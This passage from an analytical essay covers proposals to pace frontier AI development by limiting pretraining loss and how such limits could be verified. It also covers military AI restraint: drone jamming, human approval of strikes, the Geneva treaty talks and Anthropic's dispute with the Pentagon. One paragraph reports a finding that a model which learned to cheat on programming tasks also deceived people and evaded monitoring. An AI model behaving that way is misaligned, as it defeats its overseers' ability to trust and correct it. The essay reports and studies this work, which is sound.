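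Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer pretrains a model more efficiently, even with the same compute. It can also show a change of pace. Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it. OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

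Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His paper compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability. The figures below come from a summary on Sina Finance, a Chinese news site.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
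| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. A loss limit adopted in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

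Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that a limit that kept developers from improving pretraining could be counterproductive, because it would give them more reason to push reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers. Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also deceived people and evaded monitoring in situations it had not been trained on.

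### Cheating and catching up

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a developer could also manipulate its model's measured perplexity. A model that never used the letter Z would be almost as useful as any other, but its measured perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words containing a Z. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might escape notice, so auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

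Larsen and colleagues worry more about what developers would do while a limit was in force. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and their companies would save those methods for later. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, a company that broke the agreement after six months could immediately train a model as if it had about two and a half times its old compute. The gain from cheating would grow the longer everyone complied. They still support the proposal, because the delay itself is useful and companies could lift the limit gradually, but they would prefer to also limit research into better pretraining methods. They also note that Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance.

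Limiting an activity instead of its result requires defining the activity. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but not the compute they use for safety. Companies would then have an incentive to label capabilities work as safety work. Counting everything a developer does as capabilities work would be the simplest solution, but it would also restrict safety research, so they exempt some activities and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. The naval powers, by contrast, declined to define a merchant ship, which left their doubtful cases unresolved.

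Kaplan concludes that no single measure is enough and wants to also measure a model's abilities once all its training is finished and its tendency to evade monitoring. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in a METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities are also becoming harder to test. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on pacing. Outsiders can use the published figures as a baseline to check that claim.

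### Who would see the evidence

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement on pace. METR tested the idea by examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

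This reasonable worry is also the central difficulty with verification, because Anthropic least wants to inform the rivals who most need to know whether it is complying. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to state where they depended on redacted evidence. A pacing agreement could work the same way, with rivals relying on the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. But rivals would have to trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

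Loss would be easier to verify. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts for all the developers. The third party would still need access to each company's unreleased models, because a company could otherwise comply in public while training a stronger model for its own use. Karpf objected that such monitoring works only with the threat of government penalties, which a voluntary agreement on pace would lack.

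### Conduct since September

A public offer is good evidence of what a company is willing to have others quote back to it. It can also help rivals by establishing that they all see the same danger, which was one of Schulman's reasons for signing the July statement. But it is weak evidence of what the company would do if others accepted its terms, because a developer that expected Trump or China to prevent a joint slowdown could make the same offer as one that sincerely wanted it.

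On the day Amodei's essay was published, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This test is unfair to a developer that would slow down only if others did, since it would also keep going while its rivals kept going. The actions a company can take without a partner are better evidence of its intentions.

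Some of those actions followed. Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in within about two months. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures although they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and Kaplan responded twelve days later by publishing Anthropic's. Reciprocal disclosure of this kind requires companies to give up less than reciprocal restraint does, but it is necessary for it. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November, as Karpf had expected, and at the end of the month announced its delay of at least six weeks.

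A joint limit has been harder to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that by October Altman was taking OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article expressed doubt that all the developers could agree on one. In late November Altman still only hoped that the field could "agree" on common limits. Amodei's second essay set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards them. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki in December was mostly about what a limit should measure.

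Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in late 2025 to GPT-6.2 by November 2026, when it was already using a stronger model internally, and Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. These releases are clear evidence that no general slowdown had begun by then, but poor evidence of bad faith, because developers had probably started work on most of the autumn's models before Amodei wrote his essay. OpenAI's loss curve has the same limitation, because the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found began around February, and too few models have appeared since September for anyone to tell whether the companies' promises have changed it.

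Anthropic's delay should provide better evidence soon. It is set to last at least six weeks, until about 11 January 2027. If a rival releases a stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether its restraint depends on what others do.

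## State restraint in military AI

An army that holds back may lose soldiers, a more serious risk than the loss of customers an AI developer may face if it slows down alone. The closest modern parallel to the cruiser rules is therefore a limit on weapons, the rule that a human must approve each attack. Like the duty to warn a merchant ship, this rule adds a step between finding a target and destroying it, and an enemy can exploit that step. Submarines that surfaced to give a warning were exposed to guns and aircraft, and radio jamming can cut a drone off from the person who must approve its attack.

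Armies have habitually had a human choose each target, but no treaty requires this, so an army can give up the habit without breaking a law. It does so when it uses an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

### How jamming and speed make approval costly

A small attack drone like those both sides fly in Ukraine sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers by sending commands back. The pilot finds a vehicle or a soldier on the screen, decides whether to attack, and if so, flies the drone into the target. The radio link has to last at least until the pilot has decided.

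A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so with similar aerials and a clear line of sight,

noise at the drone ÷ command signal at the drone = (Pj/Pc) × (dc/dj)²

where Pj and Pc are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and dj and dc are their distances from the drone. Suppose a tank carries a jammer as powerful as the transmitter of a pilot 10 km from the drone. When the drone is 500 metres from the tank, the noise is 400 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres it is 10,000 times as strong. Pilots can switch frequencies or relay the signal through a second drone, but a jammer on the target always has the advantage of being closer. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs to see who is there.

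A drone that has lost its link can abandon the attack, fly on to a target the pilot marked earlier (terminal guidance), or search for its own target. Only the last option clearly breaks the rule. Terminal guidance satisfies most readings of it, since a human chose the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk up.

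Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the American think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that drones which could navigate without a constant link hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control. If she is right, at the midpoints of those ranges an army needs nearly seven manually controlled drones for each hit, but fewer than one and a half of the others. An army can get much of this improvement and still require human approval, by using terminal guidance after a human has chosen the target. A rule requiring approval denies it only the further gain from letting software choose, and there is no good public measurement of that gain.

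Armies have also found a way to keep the link between pilot and drone. Since 2024 Russian and Ukrainian pilots have flown drones controlled through a thin glass fibre, which unwinds behind the aircraft and cannot be jammed. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag or break. Compliance is thus possible in some conditions, with some disadvantages, as it was for the submarines that stopped ships in the Mediterranean in 1916. It also carries less risk than it did for a submarine, which endangered its whole crew by surfacing. A drone pilot who gives up an attack usually loses a cheap aircraft, though soldiers who were counting on the strike may suffer worse losses.

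A cable does not solve the separate problem of speed. If an operator needs ten seconds to check each target, thirty drones arriving within one minute would keep five operators constantly busy. For this reason, navies have for decades let some close-in guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. Those guns seldom endanger civilians, because they fire at missiles over open water, but the same argument applies to any battle that becomes too fast for people to follow. An army that automates its attacks gives its enemy a reason to automate its defence. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and jamming is itself a lawful way for soldiers to protect themselves.

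### What armies have used

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the weapons in use in Ukraine as "partially autonomous" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The public evidence from earlier years fits that description, since it is strong for terminal guidance and much weaker for weapons that choose their own targets.

| Weapon | Source of the report | What the source reported | What is uncertain |
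|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | A United Nations panel of experts | Its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator | Whether it ever chose a target this way; its Turkish maker said that an operator had to order each attack |
| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | Its Ukrainian maker | It had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight | Whether the attacks took place as described |
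| Terminal guidance, Ukraine, from 2024 | Pilots, makers and recovered drones | The drone flies itself to a target that the pilot has marked | How much it improves the hit rate |
| V2U, Russia, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence, from captured drones | It carries a computer that lets it search for and select targets | Whether the software chose the targets in actual attacks |

Makers have an incentive to exaggerate their products' abilities to buyers and to understate them when journalists ask about killing without oversight. An enemy's account is also biased, but captured hardware gives the Ukrainian report more support than a sales claim has. Even an intact drone, however, can show only what it was able to do, not whether a person approved a particular strike, whereas survivors of a submarine attack could testify that the submarine had fired without warning.

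### American policy and the nuclear statements

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, although people often think it does. A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding to send a weapon into an area before it has found anything to attack. The Pentagon still cited that version in a February 2026 contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

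The directive requires senior officials to review most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some defensive systems, such as operator-supervised weapons that protect ships and bases from sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, so the policy itself permits exceptions based on necessity.

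The first version, in 2012, barred a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link, for example through jamming, from attacking any target that an operator had not already selected. The current definitions are similar. They treat terminal guidance as semi-autonomous and a drone that finds its own target as autonomous. If the American army wanted autonomous drones, it would therefore need a review or a waiver, but not a change in policy.

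Also in 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration asks governments to check that their systems are lawful, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch the systems off. It is not binding and does not require approval of each attack. An early draft called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

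Individual governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision itself. Their statement is narrower because it does not mention the warnings and advice that would inform a leader's decision. Russia was not party to either commitment.

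### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. All 128 parties must agree to any decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons. More than a hundred states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report.

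Løvold (2026) describes the drafting from the treaty supporters' side in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put every operative part in square brackets, the mark for disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three.

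The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, but did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Guardian reported a collapse, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, reported an opening. The two accounts are compatible because governments have a new drafting process, but any one of them can stop it from producing law.

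Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible, though in that account the final objections came from Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to negotiate. AFP says more broadly that countries which already have the technology are reluctant to "have their hands tied". Most naval powers at Washington in 1921 had the same reason for keeping their submarines. They still agreed on a binding text, although it never took effect. The governments in Geneva agreed on no binding text, but they also avoided the mistake of adopting a firm rule with its main terms undefined. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next stage should work out which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows but could regulate.

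### OpenAI and Google drop their bans

Some AI developers set limits on military use before governments did. OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company removed the second phrase in January 2024. OpenAI kept a ban on using its models to "develop or use weapons".

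OpenAI explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. Verdict quotes a spokesperson as saying the aim was "to provide clarity". The objection is reasonable, because a total ban would stop a company from helping an army protect a hospital's computers. But "no military use" was as simple a line as "no gas", whereas under the narrower ban someone has to decide when help with planning, intelligence or logistics becomes help with a weapon. OpenAI did not mention rivals or a threat to the country in its explanation, so the change looks more like a move into a new market than a response to competition.

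In 2018, Google faced an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In response, it did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Fortune (2025) reported that both promises were missing from the principles Google published on 4 February 2025.

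Google's explanation in *Responsible AI* was that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. This resembles an argument from reciprocity, but Google did not name a rival or anything a rival had done. A company can make such an argument at any time, because there will always be some competition. The argument also does not explain why leading in AI required Google to work on weapons.

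### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its limits on how the American government could use Claude, and the government punished it. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025, with those terms in place, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

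That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

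Anthropic refused. Amodei argued that current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. But he also said that autonomous weapons might "prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. The limit on autonomous weapons was more like an if-then commitment than a ban, because Anthropic could have lifted it once the technology improved.

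The Pentagon argued mainly that elected leaders decide how the military fights within the law, and that a supplier with its own conditions could gain a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception, and that one executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon's position, citing the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

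This concern is serious, but the evidence for it was thin. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see how the Pentagon used it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close here". That is hard to reconcile with believing that the company was a potential saboteur.

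On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order. It announced that nobody could use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language it published, however, allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from controlling such weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every strike, so that clause may rule out much less than the announcement implies.

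OpenAI relies more on how it delivers its models, which run in the cloud under its own safety systems. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That is convincing for a jammed drone, which can reach neither its pilot nor the cloud, but less so for a weapon with a working link. OpenAI had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to other developers, and said that Anthropic should not have been designated a risk. Even so, the Pentagon had a willing supplier within a day of Anthropic's refusal, which made it much easier to do without Anthropic.

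Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an adversary, but Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law behind it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They reasoned that although Anthropic could not change an installed model, it shaped the behaviour of every new version through training.

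The majority also accepted an argument from military necessity, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, giving weight to what it called an "active military conflict". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion, and warned that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

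Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Neither court considered whether Claude should guide weapons. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Anthropic wins completely, it can refuse without the further penalties, but the Pentagon can still buy from someone else. A refusal would also have little effect on the battlefield. The software that steers a jammed drone is usually a compact image-recognition program on a cheap onboard computer, and armies do not need a frontier developer to build one. Restrictions on large models matter more for surveillance, planning operations and choosing targets in bulk.

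Anthropic also came under pressure from its own government, which, as a customer, penalised the company for a restraint that, by Amodei's account, had not yet interfered with any military use. In the submarine cases, by contrast, navies abandoned the cruiser rules because of what the enemy did or might do.

### Two rules compared

Human approval of every strike and human control of nuclear launch differ in how well they meet some of the conditions that helped earlier restraints last, though they sound like the same principle. These ratings are judgements, like the earlier ones for gas and submarines.

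| Test | Human approval of every strike | Human control of nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fair: approval could cover one target, a list or a whole area | High for the order to launch; low for the warnings and advice behind it |
| Ability to comply | Good with a working link; poor under jamming or mass attack | Good: leaders already make this decision |
| Visibility of breaches | Poor: a software change can turn one kind of drone into the other | Poor: outsiders cannot inspect a command system |

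The first rule is clear only if it specifies how much thought an approval must involve. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a target in Gaza that an AI system had suggested, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account. If the officers were right, humans approved those attacks, but their approval protected very few people. A rule that specified how much a person must know before approving an attack would be better, but it would take longer to follow.

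The nuclear rule looks more durable because states have less to gain by breaking it. Breaches of both rules are hard to see, so visibility cannot explain the difference. An army whose drones are failing under jamming gains something immediately by letting software choose targets. A nuclear power gains little by removing the human from a launch decision, and it risks a war that nobody ordered. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. In the repeated game described earlier, a state has no reason to commit a breach that brings no gain, even if nobody would detect it. The nuclear rule also depends less on reciprocity, since a state whose rival has automated its launch system has little reason to copy it.

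An exception is that a government may want retaliation to be automatic if it fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, although according to most accounts officers in a bunker kept the final decision. The greater danger to the rule is probably the gap that Biden and Xi left, since a president with ten minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on would still formally be in control.

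### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. Those who think this law is enough, including the United States in most of these debates, argue that it should regulate what a weapon does, whether a person or software chose the target. A weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target is already illegal, and a commander who launches one is responsible for it. If software eventually makes fewer mistakes than a tired soldier, requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths. Rules written early can also set the wrong limits, as in 1899, when delegates banned gas in shells but not in cylinders.

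Supporters of a treaty reply that these duties assume a person who can weigh the circumstances. A commander who sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for vehicles cannot know what will be near the one it finds. If the drone hits a bus, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended or foresaw the result. Governments are supposed to review new weapons for legality, but many do not, and those that do seldom publish the results.

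Existing law limits the harm that a strike may cause, but it does not settle who must make the decision, and governments disagree about this. The OpenAI contract promises to keep humans in control wherever the law requires it, which adds nothing where the law has no such requirement. But a treaty that required human approval of every strike would be hardest to follow in the conditions that make autonomy attractive, much as the cruiser rules were hardest to follow near patrols and armed ships.

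The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would be limited by type of target, area and duration. An army could then let a drone whose control link is jammed hunt for tanks, but not for soldiers on foot. These rules would be easier to obey, and they describe the harm they are meant to prevent. But compliance would not be much easier to check, because an engineer can retrain the same software to recognise people.

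Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use of mines among its members. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.
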